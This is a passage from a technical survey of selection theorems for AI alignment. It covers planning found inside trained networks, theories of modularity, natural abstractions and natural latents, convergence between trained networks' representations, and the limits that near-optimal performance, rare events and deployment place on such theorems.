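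Researchers can at least test whether the conclusion is ever true by studying trained networks. The evidence has to be causal, because a network may contain information about a future output that it never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from ones that change the output when altered.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the stricter standard to five Qwen-3 language models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this kind of task consistently, although smaller ones had internal features that promoted the right answer. When writing rhymes, the models kept track of what to rhyme with, but even the large ones did not plan backwards from the rhyme. Anticipating a future word is also a modest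 kind of planning that falls short of search, because it doesn't require the model to compare possible continuations.

The clearest case is a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It was trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network stores planned routes in 59 of its 96 internal channels. For instance, high activity at a square in a "right" channel represents a plan to push a box right from there. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Rewriting the channels for box and agent movements to represent a different action made the network take that action 88%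 of the time.

The network builds a route forwards from each box and backwards from the targets. Obstacles send negative values back along a path, which removes dead ends, and the stronger of two competing routes then suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained. They conclude that mesa-optimisers that pursue goals exist, and they have a good case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But the result doesn't show that playing Sokoban well *requires* a planner, and the network's design helped it plan by letting it run its layers three times before each move.

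Wentworth's conclusion fits this network less well. The same weights extend a route and encode how each move changes a position, so the search and the partial world model are not separate parts. No one can give the network a new kind of goal either. Training penalized it 0.1 points per step, but the activity along a route doesn't reflect the route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes comes from how the search runs, so an engineer wouldn't find it in a separate goal component.

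## Modular internal structure

Whether a network like the Sokoban player develops a separate goal component is one case of the more general question of when selection produces separate parts of any kind. Wentworth hoped that theorems about the general question could lead to theorems about modules for goals, world models and search.

A system is *modular* if it consists of parts joined by narrow interfaces. For Wentworth, a narrow interface is one with few dimensions. The mopping robot's vision system might have 10,000 adjustable weights but pass only one number, the probability that the floor is dirty, to the part that controls the mop. The robot's owner could then fit a new camera and retrain the vision system without changing the other parts.

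Organisms are modular at many scales. Wentworth's examples include proteins whose subunits still work when fused to other proteins, and flies that grow legs in place of antennae when biologists manipulate particular genes.

### Wiring, function and information

People use the word "modular" for at least three different properties:

- *Modular wiring*: most connections run within groups of units, and few run between groups.
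- *Modular function*: each group does one job, so damage to it mainly affects that job.
- *Modular information*: each group needs only a little information from the others.

Wiring is the easiest to measure. For a network with L links, divided into groups, the usual score is

Q = Σ_g [L_g/L − (d_g/2L)²],

where L_g is the number of links inside group g and d_g is the number of link ends attached to its units. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group, and the second is the share that would do so if the links joined units at random. Suppose that two groups of four units each have all six possible internal links, with one link between the groups. Then 12 of the 13 links are internal, against an expected half, so Q = 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. If all eight units were linked to one another, no division would score above 0.

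A high or low Q need not reflect what the network computes. Two wires that carry the same signal to the same unit with weights of 1 and −1 cancel out, so they add connections without affecting the unit. Correlated activity can mislead too. If spills usually leave stains, a puddle detector and a stain detector will tend to fire together even if neither signals the other. To test whether they communicate, an experimenter has to force one to give an unusual output and see whether the other responds.

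Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, look for functional modules by grouping units that function similarly, which requires a definition of functional similarity. They say that how to define and quantify modularity is an open problem. A selection theorem about modularity would need a definition of it to state its conclusion.

### Goals that vary in a modular way

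In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. When the task was always to check for a pattern on the left and one on the right, the networks evolved a non-modular structure. When the task kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", they evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch. In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth generalises this to the claim that a system's modularity evolves to match that of its environment.

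Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, followed this up with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A robot with two mops can illustrate why varying goals might favour modules. Each room has a sensor that reads 1 for a dirty floor and −1 for a clean one. The kitchen mop's effort is

a × (kitchen reading) + b × (hall reading),

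and it should equal the kitchen reading. During weeks when both floors are dirty, any weights with a + b = 1 will do, including a half each. During weeks when the kitchen is dirty and the hall is clean, the weights need a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both conditions, and these weights disconnect the kitchen mop from the hall sensor. A robot that starts with a half each, and makes the smallest change that suits the second kind of week, arrives at exactly these weights. It then needs no further change when the first kind returns.

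This works because only one pair of weights suits both kinds of week. In a larger network, many non-modular solutions might also handle the switch.

In 2022, a team mentored by Wentworth set out to find selection theorems for modularity and began by repeating the retina experiment. The networks did not become modular whether the goal varied or not, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't help. The team used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original experiment and did not repeat a second experiment with logic circuits. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks fine-tuned to that one switch. They proposed drawing new goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that networks could not be fine-tuned to a particular change. The project produced conjectures and a proposed measure of communication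 between modules, but no selection theorem.

Increased modularity also failed to evolve in the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, where the target pattern of gene activity alternated over time. This was true for every combination of parameters tested, and also when only half of the genes had to respond to the alternating target. An earlier study of gene networks had found increased modularity, but it presented two partly overlapping targets simultaneously and represented the genes differently.

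### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the retina task fixed and penalised the networks' connections instead. They ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations with selection for performance alone, and another 50 in which selection also favoured low connection costs. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it affected selection only a quarter of the time.

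| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already mastered the first task, so the difference isn't due to a better starting score.

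They also searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity, and found perfect networks throughout the range. So high-scoring networks need not be modular on this task. A theorem would have to include the cost of connections in the selection pressure, and even then it could probably establish only a tendency, since 44% of the trials with a connection cost did not separate the two sides.

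The connection cost also made wiring more modular on a task that does not divide into parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Modular wiring is therefore weak evidence that a network has split its task into subtasks. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

Clune and colleagues did find that varying the goals increased modularity in their simulations, and that adding a connection cost increased it further. The 2022 failure therefore suggests that the effect of varying goals depends on details of the simulation, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Connection costs look like a more dependable cause of modularity, at least in brains, where wiring uses material and energy. It is less clear how large these costs are in bacterial signalling networks, which are also modular.

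### Counting free parameters

Wentworth hoped to derive modularity from the breadth of optima, since selection has trouble finding narrow ones. In his first argument, he counts the parameters that affect only the inside of a module. The robot's vision system has 10,000 weights and passes on one number per image. Keeping that number correct for 1,000 training images imposes 1,000 conditions. To a first approximation, this leaves at least 9,000 independent directions in which the weights can change very slightly without affecting the rest of the robot. If the vision system passed on 20 numbers per image, there would be 20,000 conditions and perhaps no free directions.

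By the same count, however, a non-modular network with 10,000 weights and one output per image also has at least 9,000 free directions. The argument therefore shows that a modular system can have a broad optimum, but not that its optimum is broader than a non-modular system's.

A better comparison would use each weight's effect on the output for each training example. According to *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, an optimum has more flat directions when the effects for some examples are linear combinations of the effects for others. An argument for modularity would have to show that narrow interfaces produce more of this linear dependence.

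Wentworth adds a version he calls more questionable, in which a typical mutation damages only one module and the rest of the system keeps working. This helps only if the system can manage without the damaged module, and a mopping robot may not be able to manage without vision. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that modules might do the opposite in the evolution of body plans. There, they seem to let a small mutation make a large change that isn't automatically harmful, such as adding a body segment.

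### The determinant argument

The second argument concerns the curvature of the loss around an optimum. If δ is a small change to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ. For two parameters, let the diagonal entries of H be 1 and let the off-diagonal entry, which measures their interaction, be c. Then

rise in loss = ½(δ₁² + δ₂² + 2cδ₁δ₂), and det H = 1 − c².

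Wentworth pointed out that interaction lowers the determinant, and concluded that the peak is broadest when the interaction is small. But the region in which the loss rises by at most ε is an ellipse with an area of

2πε / √(det H),

so a *lower* determinant means a larger region. Raising c from 0 to 0.9 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.19 and makes the region about 2.3 times larger. The circle becomes an ellipse 3.2 times as long and 0.73 times as wide, because a change in one parameter can now compensate for a change in the other. The same is true with more parameters. If the curvature within each module stays fixed, Fischer's inequality implies that interactions between modules can never make the region smaller.

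When a reader questioned the argument, Wentworth replied that he had plausibly made a sign error that reversed the conclusion. He had been picturing a round peak as broad and a long, thin one as narrow, and suspected he had held the wrong quantities fixed. The post still contains the original argument.

Even with the correct sign, whether selection favours interaction depends on what "broad" means. The table compares the two peaks on three measures, each scaled so that the peak without interaction equals 1.

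| Measure | No interaction | Interaction of 0.9 | Broader peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the near-optimal region | 1 | 2.3 | With interaction |
| Average loss from independent random changes | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Loss from the worst change of a given size | 1 | 1.9 | Without interaction |

The first measure matters if selection picks at random among good designs, and the second if it penalises small random mutations. The third matters for gradient descent, which is unstable when its steps are too large for the steepest direction. With a step size of 1.5, it settles at the peak without interaction. At the other peak, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by 1 − 1.5 × 1.9 = −1.85, so it moves away from that peak. Wentworth's conclusion might still hold for gradient descent with large steps, although for a different reason. That argument would also be about interactions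 between parameters, and a theorem would have to connect those interactions to modules.

### When the determinant is zero

Large networks usually have directions in which the loss doesn't change at all. The determinant is then zero and the formula for the area breaks down. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such cases, asks how quickly the near-optimal region shrinks as the allowed loss ε approaches zero. Its volume behaves like

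V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and a smaller value means a broader optimum. An ordinary peak with d parameters has λ = d/2, and each completely flat direction reduces λ by one half. With two parameters and no flat direction, making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 100 times smaller. If one of the directions is flat, the region becomes only 10 times smaller.

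This gives breadth a meaning for real networks, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect modules. Researchers have proved that some kinds of flatness are associated with sparse interactions between a network's features. But sparsely interacting features need not form separate groups, because a few links per feature can be enough to connect the whole network. The 2022 team reported that modular solutions tended to be broader in preliminary experiments on the retina task. This pattern would be useful if it held in larger networks, but the two arguments above don't explain it.

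### Memory for separate blocks of tasks

Nayebi's route to modularity doesn't use breadth or connection costs. It supposes that the tests an agent faces fall into blocks, such as questions about the kitchen and questions about the hall, and that block i makes up a share pᵢ of them. Within that block, let μᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of histories and test exposes a harmful merger, where memory treats the histories alike but the test calls for opposite clear bets. Nayebi proves that

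μᵢ ≤ 2δ̄ / (pᵢ c(γ)),

where δ̄ is the average regret over all the tests and c(γ) is the minimum cost of a wrong clear bet, as in the theorem about memory. The proof is short. Regret in one block cannot exceed δ̄/pᵢ, or that block alone would push the average above δ̄. Applying the memory theorem to the block then gives the bound.

With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, a block containing half the tests can have harmful mergers in at most 30% of cases. For a block containing a tenth of the tests, the bound is 150%, which is no restriction. An agent can therefore do well overall while remembering nothing useful for a rare kind of task.

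Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity", but it doesn't require separate memories. Suppose the robot has to remember whether the kitchen is dirty and whether the hall is. It could use one bit to store whether the kitchen is dirty and another to store whether the two floors differ. This memory keeps every distinction that either block needs, so it satisfies the corollary, even though the robot has to read both bits to tell whether the hall is dirty.

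The corollary also holds however someone divides the tests into blocks, even if they put the odd-numbered tests in one block and the even-numbered ones in another. Nayebi's discussion lists modular specialisation among the "inevitable structural consequences of task competence", which is a much stronger claim than the corollary establishes. A proof of separate parts would need some further pressure, such as a penalty for reading bits that a question doesn't require.

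### Networks trained by gradient descent

Evidence that trained networks are modular is mixed, partly because it depends on the measure. Researchers who had found modular wiring in trained networks repeated the analysis with a different measure and found no more modularity than expected by chance. The Sokoban network is only partly modular in function. It has particular channels for plans but no separate parts for search and world model.

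Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same picture but were created in different ways. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce those images. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. The researchers call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network splits what should be one concept across several places and mixes together concepts that should be separate.

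These small networks each drew one picture, so they are weak evidence about large models trained on varied data. But they show that gradient descent can reach the right output without finding an available modular solution. The bred networks had no fixed target and changed in small steps, with people selecting what to build on at each stage. A selection theorem about modularity may therefore need to account for the path selection follows as well as the final performance it rewards.

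## Natural abstractions as the variables of a world model

Two networks can draw the same skull but represent its parts differently. Similarly, two agents can make the same predictions using different concepts. The theorems about world models don't determine which concepts an agent will use, because they take the states as given. Richens and colleagues recover the probability that mopping turns a dirty floor into a clean one, but the person questioning the agent supplies the states "dirty" and "clean". A robot that learns from a camera has to find its own variables, which might be unrecognisable to humans.

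According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, they mostly won't be. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts:

- Many kinds of agent under selection pressure in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions.
- These are mostly the abstractions that humans use.
- They consist mostly of information that matters at a distance.

His everyday evidence is that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a baby must already expect words to refer to certain kinds of thing. This is good evidence that humans share their abstractions, but humans also share a brain design, so it is much weaker evidence about other agents.

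Wentworth's *telephone theorem* applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. It implies that information about an object can matter arbitrarily far away only if it passes from each region to the next with almost no loss. In a long train of gears, for example, the first gear's speed affects the last gear, but noise along the way wipes out information about the vibrations of the first gear's atoms.

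### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give these ideas a precise form. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what an agent observes. A latent Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each part determines Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

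Both conditions have approximate versions. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is given, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of four kinds of coin, which land heads 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 1,000 times. If the first 500 flips include 400 heads, the last 500 will probably include about 400 too, so the halves are dependent. But to someone who knows the coin's bias, the first half gives no further information about the second. Either half is also enough to identify the bias, leaving less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty. The bias is therefore a natural latent.

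| Variable | Makes the halves independent? | Can be worked out from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Almost always |
| Which side is likelier | No | Almost always |
| The full list of the first 500 results | Yes | No, only from the first |

Knowing only that heads is more likely doesn't distinguish a 60% coin from an 80% one, so the two halves still share about one bit of information. The full list of flips makes the halves independent, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from the first half, but nobody could reconstruct the list from the second half alone.

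If the coin's bias can instead be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, no number of flips determines it exactly, so the latent has to be a rounded version. Suppose the latent records only which tenth of the range contains the bias. Seeing half of the flips then leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the two halves still share about 0.6 bits of information given the latent, down from 3.4 bits without it. Coarser rounding reduces the uncertainty about the latent but increases the information the halves still share.

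Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always agree on the value of something and are independent given that value. If a floor is equally likely to be dirty or clean, a single reading from the mopping robot's camera leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty about its condition, so the condition is not a natural latent between two readings. It is a natural latent between two sets of 20 readings, to within 0.001 bits, if the camera's errors are independent. An explainer also called *Natural Latents* makes a similar point about dogs, whose general properties are a natural latent between two random groups of them if each group is large and varied enough to reveal those properties.

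### Translating between two predictors

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same observations. It assumes that:

- they divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign them the same probabilities;
- each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent may still not be a function of hers. If hers is the coin's bias and his is the full list of the first 500 flips, the list determines the bias but not the other way around. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

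The proof is short in the exact case. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Alice's latent, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

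With small errors, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given Bob's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is Bob's mediation error and ε_red is Alice's redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. The coin's bias therefore determines which side won a batch to within about 0.12 bits. The bound is looser if Alice and Bob both round the bias to a tenth of the range but draw the boundaries in different places. It then allows about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, which contains only 3.3.

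The bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows, so grouping observations into a few large parts is usually better. The theorem does not limit how complicated the translation can be.

### Predictors that nearly agree

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how it can fail when their predictions differ. Suppose X₁ is a message of a million random bits and X₂ is the output of a communication line carrying it. Alice is almost certain that the line works perfectly, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its producing pure noise. Bob has these probabilities reversed. Only about 50 bits of evidence, far fewer than the million in the message, would bring either of them round to the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's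 is empty, and each meets the mediation and redundancy conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

One reader doubted that this was a defect, since a single short experiment can overturn a theory of the brain and the concepts that go with it. That seems right for Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether the line works at all. But real agents never agree exactly, so applying the theorem to them requires a better measure of near-agreement. The post partly fixes this by constructing latents in a particular way, so that Alice and Bob roughly agree on what each value implies about the message, but the general error bound for this construction grows with the number of parts.

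A later result concerns a looser kind of latent, called *stochastic*, which the observations don't have to determine. The condition is only that someone who has seen one part of the observations would learn little more about the latent from the other. The exact bias of a coin qualifies to within half a bit, because doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate only by a factor of √2. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that an ordinary natural latent with comparable errors exists whenever a stochastic one does, but one step was wrong. In August 2026, Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof for two observed parts, written with the help of AI models. It guarantees that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound that others soon cut to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. For the coin,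 a factor of 96 would allow an error far larger than the 3.4 bits that the two halves of the flips share.

### From translation to selection

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines claims that have very different support.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Natural latents exist in an environment | Proved for distributions that meet the stated conditions; argued informally for gases, dogs and other real things |
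| Two predictors can translate between their latents | Proved, if they agree about the observations and their latents meet the conditions |
| Selection favours systems that use natural latents | Not proved in general |

Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition for the last claim. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with little room to store or send information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it.

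Good performance alone does not guarantee that a system's internal variables match natural abstractions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that an optimal system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt the results just before output, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expects the pressure toward natural abstractions to come from broad and robust optima. He also argues that an agent with goals about distant things can affect them only through information that persists over that distance, which gives it a reason to care about abstractions. When asked which agents would converge, he said that the mathematics did not yet cover the question.

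The Gooder Regulator theorem gives part of an answer in the exact case. Suppose a robot sees X₁, stores as little as it can, and then faces varied tasks about X₂. By the theorem, its memory distinguishes two observations exactly when they lead to different posteriors over X₂. If X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent, these are the observations that give the latent different values, so the memory matches the latent up to relabelling. But this argument assumes the bottleneck, perfect performance and the smallest possible memory, and Nayebi's result about matching memories also assumes minimality. Both results would still hold if the memory stored only an encrypted label.

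### Agents as abstractions

Wentworth also wants to use abstraction to explain which parts of the physical world are agents. The laws of physics contain no boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and atoms have no type signature. He proposes that a chunk of the world is an agent if a model of type (A → B) → A summarises nearly all the information about that chunk that matters far away.

The mopping robot's choice of which floors to mop affects the rest of the house, but the exact positions of its atoms make no lasting difference there. A good summary of the robot might be that it mops whenever its forecast favours mopping. This summary takes a forecast and returns an action, so it has the right type. For a rock, the information that matters at a distance is probably its mass and position, and a forecast would add nothing.

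This would answer Wentworth's question about embedding in a way that depends less on the observer, because physics determines which information survives. The answer can still depend on the observer's location. If an antenna on a house sent a television programme in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another, each direction would have its own abstractions.

The proposal also needs a rule against trivial summaries, because a function that ignores its model also has the type (A → B) → A. Even with such a rule, a look-up table copied from a planner would count as an agent, because it takes the same actions and therefore has nearly the same distant effects. The proposal could thus locate an agent without revealing its architecture. Wentworth expects to find selection theorems about this kind of embedding but has not proved one.

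### Convergence between trained networks

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They tested it on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models.

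Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. The two models agreed on 13.5% of the neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but on only 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models kept agreeing as the collection grew. An overlap of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce, and Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine structure.

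Similarity scores can also mislead. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider networks can score as similar even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

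*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, the scale and whether exact distances counted. For each model, the researchers joined all the items into one tree with the smallest possible total link length, then compared which pairs the trees linked. More capable models agreed more about these links, even after the correction. The trend flattened when the link lengths also had to match. So models seem to converge beyond small neighbourhoods, but more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

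Some similarity may come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, and only 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates the measure used here, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret, but the result does show that a high score need not come from learning.

None of these measures tests for natural latents directly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't imply that a vision model and a language model will agree, because the two models predict different observations. Two language models come closer to meeting its assumptions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) cites work in which Jha and colleagues translated between different models' numerical representations of text without matched examples. Their result is good evidence that translation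 is sometimes possible in practice, although the models may have learned from similar human writing.

The closest result to a selection theorem covers *deep linear networks*, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports a proof that these networks converge on similar representations because of a bias in stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples of the data. The survey suggests that the cause in more varied networks may be structure in the data, which is closer to what Wentworth has in mind.

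Even complete convergence between networks would not show that they use human abstractions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two independently trained systems could both learn a distinction for which humans have no adequate description.

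## Approximation and robustness needed for use in alignment

A theorem about which concepts networks converge on would help a developer only if it applied to the developer's own network. Training lasts for a limited time and covers a limited sample of situations, and the finished network scores well but not perfectly. It then goes to work somewhere at least slightly different. Suppose a company has trained a mopping robot and wants to put 10,000 copies of it into offices. Before relying on a selection theorem, it would need the theorem to meet six requirements:

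- *Near-optimal performance.* Nobody can show that a trained robot is exactly optimal, so the conclusion must hold for robots that fall a little short.
- *Deployment.* The company wants to predict what the robot will do in the offices, not just in the test rooms.
- *Finite search.* The conclusion must hold for robots that gradient descent finds from a finite sample, not just for the best robot that could exist.
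- *Further training.* The company will keep updating the robot, and the conclusion should survive the updates.
- *Location.* An engineer who wants to inspect or correct the robot's goal has to know where to look.
- *Combination.* Predicting the robot's behaviour takes both its world model and its goal, which different theorems address.

### Near-optimal policies without the structure

A theorem about exactly optimal agents can fail when selection allows a small shortfall. A robot that is optimal both in the ordinary room and in the room with the dog must treat clean and dirty floors differently. Suppose 95% of training takes place in the room with the dog, and the robot is scored on its average performance. A robot that always mops, whether the floor is clean or dirty, is optimal with the dog and falls short by 0.08 without it. Its average shortfall is 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, so a selection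 process that tolerates a shortfall of 0.004 can keep it.

This construction works for any structure that only some tests require. Suppose a share q of tests require it, and a policy without it loses Δ on each of those tests but is optimal on the rest. The policy then falls short of optimal by qΔ on average, so a theorem can exclude it only if the permitted shortfall is less than qΔ.

A more serious case involves the prediction tasks that Nayebi uses to recover transition probabilities. The agent bets that a transition will occur at most k times in N attempts, or more than k times. Consider a machine that always bets on "at most k" and then moves at random until it has made the attempts. For each k, its regret is no greater than the probability of more than k successes. Adding these probabilities over all k gives the expected number of successes, which is NP if each attempt succeeds with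 probability P. There are N + 1 values of k, so

average regret ≤ NP / (N + 1) < P.

In an environment with 20 states, the average of P over the possible next states is 1/20. The machine's average regret is therefore below 0.05 in every such environment, even though the machine contains no information about any of them.

### Average and worst-case guarantees

The machine does not contradict Nayebi's theorem. With 100 attempts, a margin γ of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the guaranteed average error is

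1.73/√100 + 1.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25,

plus smaller terms. Applied to the machine, the recovery procedure returns a probability of 0 for every transition, with an average error of 0.05. This is well within the guarantee, but anyone could do as well by writing down a table of zeros. A sharper form of the bound, which takes account of how unlikely most transitions are, gives about 0.15 for 20 states. That is still three times the error of the zeros.

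The machine does not meet the worst-case condition of Richens and colleagues, because when a transition is almost certain, its bet on "at most 0" nearly always fails. But the agents they trained do not meet the condition either, since each of them failed some goals completely.

Testers would also struggle to check a worst-case condition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 attempts, each transition gives 25 useful goals, or 50,000 in all. If testers try 1,000 of these at random and the robot does acceptably on every one, they can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of the goals, which could still be 150 goals.

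Sampling can estimate average regret much more easily than worst-case regret, which is a good reason to want average-case theorems, but their conclusions are weaker. If the average error over 2,000 transitions is 0.01, 20 of them could be completely wrong. Choosing the tests more carefully would help. Nayebi requires a balance between the two bets that would penalise a machine that always makes the same one, but this requirement applies only to the results about partial observability, not to the theorem about transition probabilities.

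### Rare events

Even the worst-case theorem permits large relative errors about unlikely events, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that mopping has a probability of 0.001 of sending water into a floor socket. If each of the 10,000 robots mops once a day, there will be about ten accidents a day. For an optimal agent and goals of depth 51, the guaranteed error is

√(2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 50) ≈ 0.006,

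which is six times the probability itself.

Someone who doesn't know the true probability is in a worse position. Goals of depth 51 allow 25 attempts. An optimal robot prefers "no accidents" to "at least one" whenever 25 safe moppings in a row are more likely than not, which is true for any accident probability below about 0.027. So its choices on these goals are the same whether accidents never happen or happen once in 40 moppings. Reducing the guaranteed error to half the true probability would take goals of depth 8,000. If the agent may choose at random, the version Cifuentes proved gives an error of about 0.066 at depth 51, even for an optimal agent.

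Bets against lotteries don't avoid the problem. With 1,000 evenly spaced lotteries, an average regret of one in a million still allows a typical error of about 0.0015.

These tasks count every success equally. If an accident instead subtracted 100 points, accidents would lower the average score for mopping by 0.1 points, and a robot that ignored them could score well below the best possible. A theorem meant for safety probably needs a performance measure that weights outcomes by the harm they do.

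### From training to deployment

A heavy penalty for an accident has no effect on training if the accident never happens there, and the chance of seeing no accident in 1,000 moppings is about 37%. Finite sampling can therefore remove the pressure to prepare for rare accidents, whereas Wentworth expects it to favour robust designs.

Deployment can also change what the robot's actions do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for more output and makes it colder. Richens and Everitt address changes like this one, but they assume that the agent is told about each change and does well after all of them. Their framework covers changes to variables already in the causal network, but it doesn't naturally cover the arrival of a new variable, such as an office cat.

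Coverage also depends on what people ask the system to do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents that can carry out instructions in ordinary language must have partial world models, which predict the results of actions that serve some user's intention. In tabletop robotics tasks, using these models narrowed the search for a plan and led to higher rewards than using full world models. For safety, however, the missing predictions could be the important ones, because an evaluator may want to know what the robot expects from an action that no user would request.

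Further training can remove a structure that earlier training required. Suppose that in 20% of cases, the right bet is clear but depends on whether the dog is there. By Nayebi's memory theorem, a robot that never remembered the dog would have a regret of at least 0.067, so a robot with a regret of 0.05 must remember it at least sometimes. The company then retrains the robot in offices where only 2% of cases are like this. The theorem's minimum regret for a robot that never remembers the dog falls to 0.007. The robot could therefore lose its record of the dog with no visible change in its score, then fail when it returned to a house with a dog.

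### Locating the structure

Levine points out that the theorem of Richens and Everitt leaves open how the agent represents the recovered causal model, or whether it does so at all. Finding such a representation requires looking inside the agent. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) did this for an agent trained to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, produces both a policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The researchers altered one feature of a state, held the rest fixed, and observed how the estimate changed. They concluded that after enough training the critic contains a world model, although it was not trained to predict future states.

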